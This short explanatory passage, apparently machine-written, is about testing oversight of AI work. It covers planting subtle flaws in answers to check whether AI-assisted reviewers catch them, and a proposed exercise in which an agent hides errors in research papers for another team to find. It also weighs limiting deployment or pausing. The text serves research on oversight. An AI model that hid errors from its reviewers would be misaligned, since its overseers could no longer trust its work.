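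Like the clinic manager, the developer can test reviewers by planting known faults in the work they check. Leike recommends taking a real answer, introducing a subtle flaw, and showing reviewers either the original or the flawed version. Comparing reviewers with and without AI assistance shows whether the assistance helps them find the flaw. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar but larger test, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them.

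Reviewers who find nearly all the planted errors have shown only that they can find the kinds of errors somebody knew how to plant. The test would not include the errors that Bowkis and colleagues fear most, such as those in arguments too difficult for any person to follow. For these, the developer can only do what any author who can't judge part of a delivery can do, which is limit its use, keep the old system or refuse. Carlsmith considers holding back extremely important but worries that it will be hard to achieve on a large scale, such as through a lasting worldwide pause.
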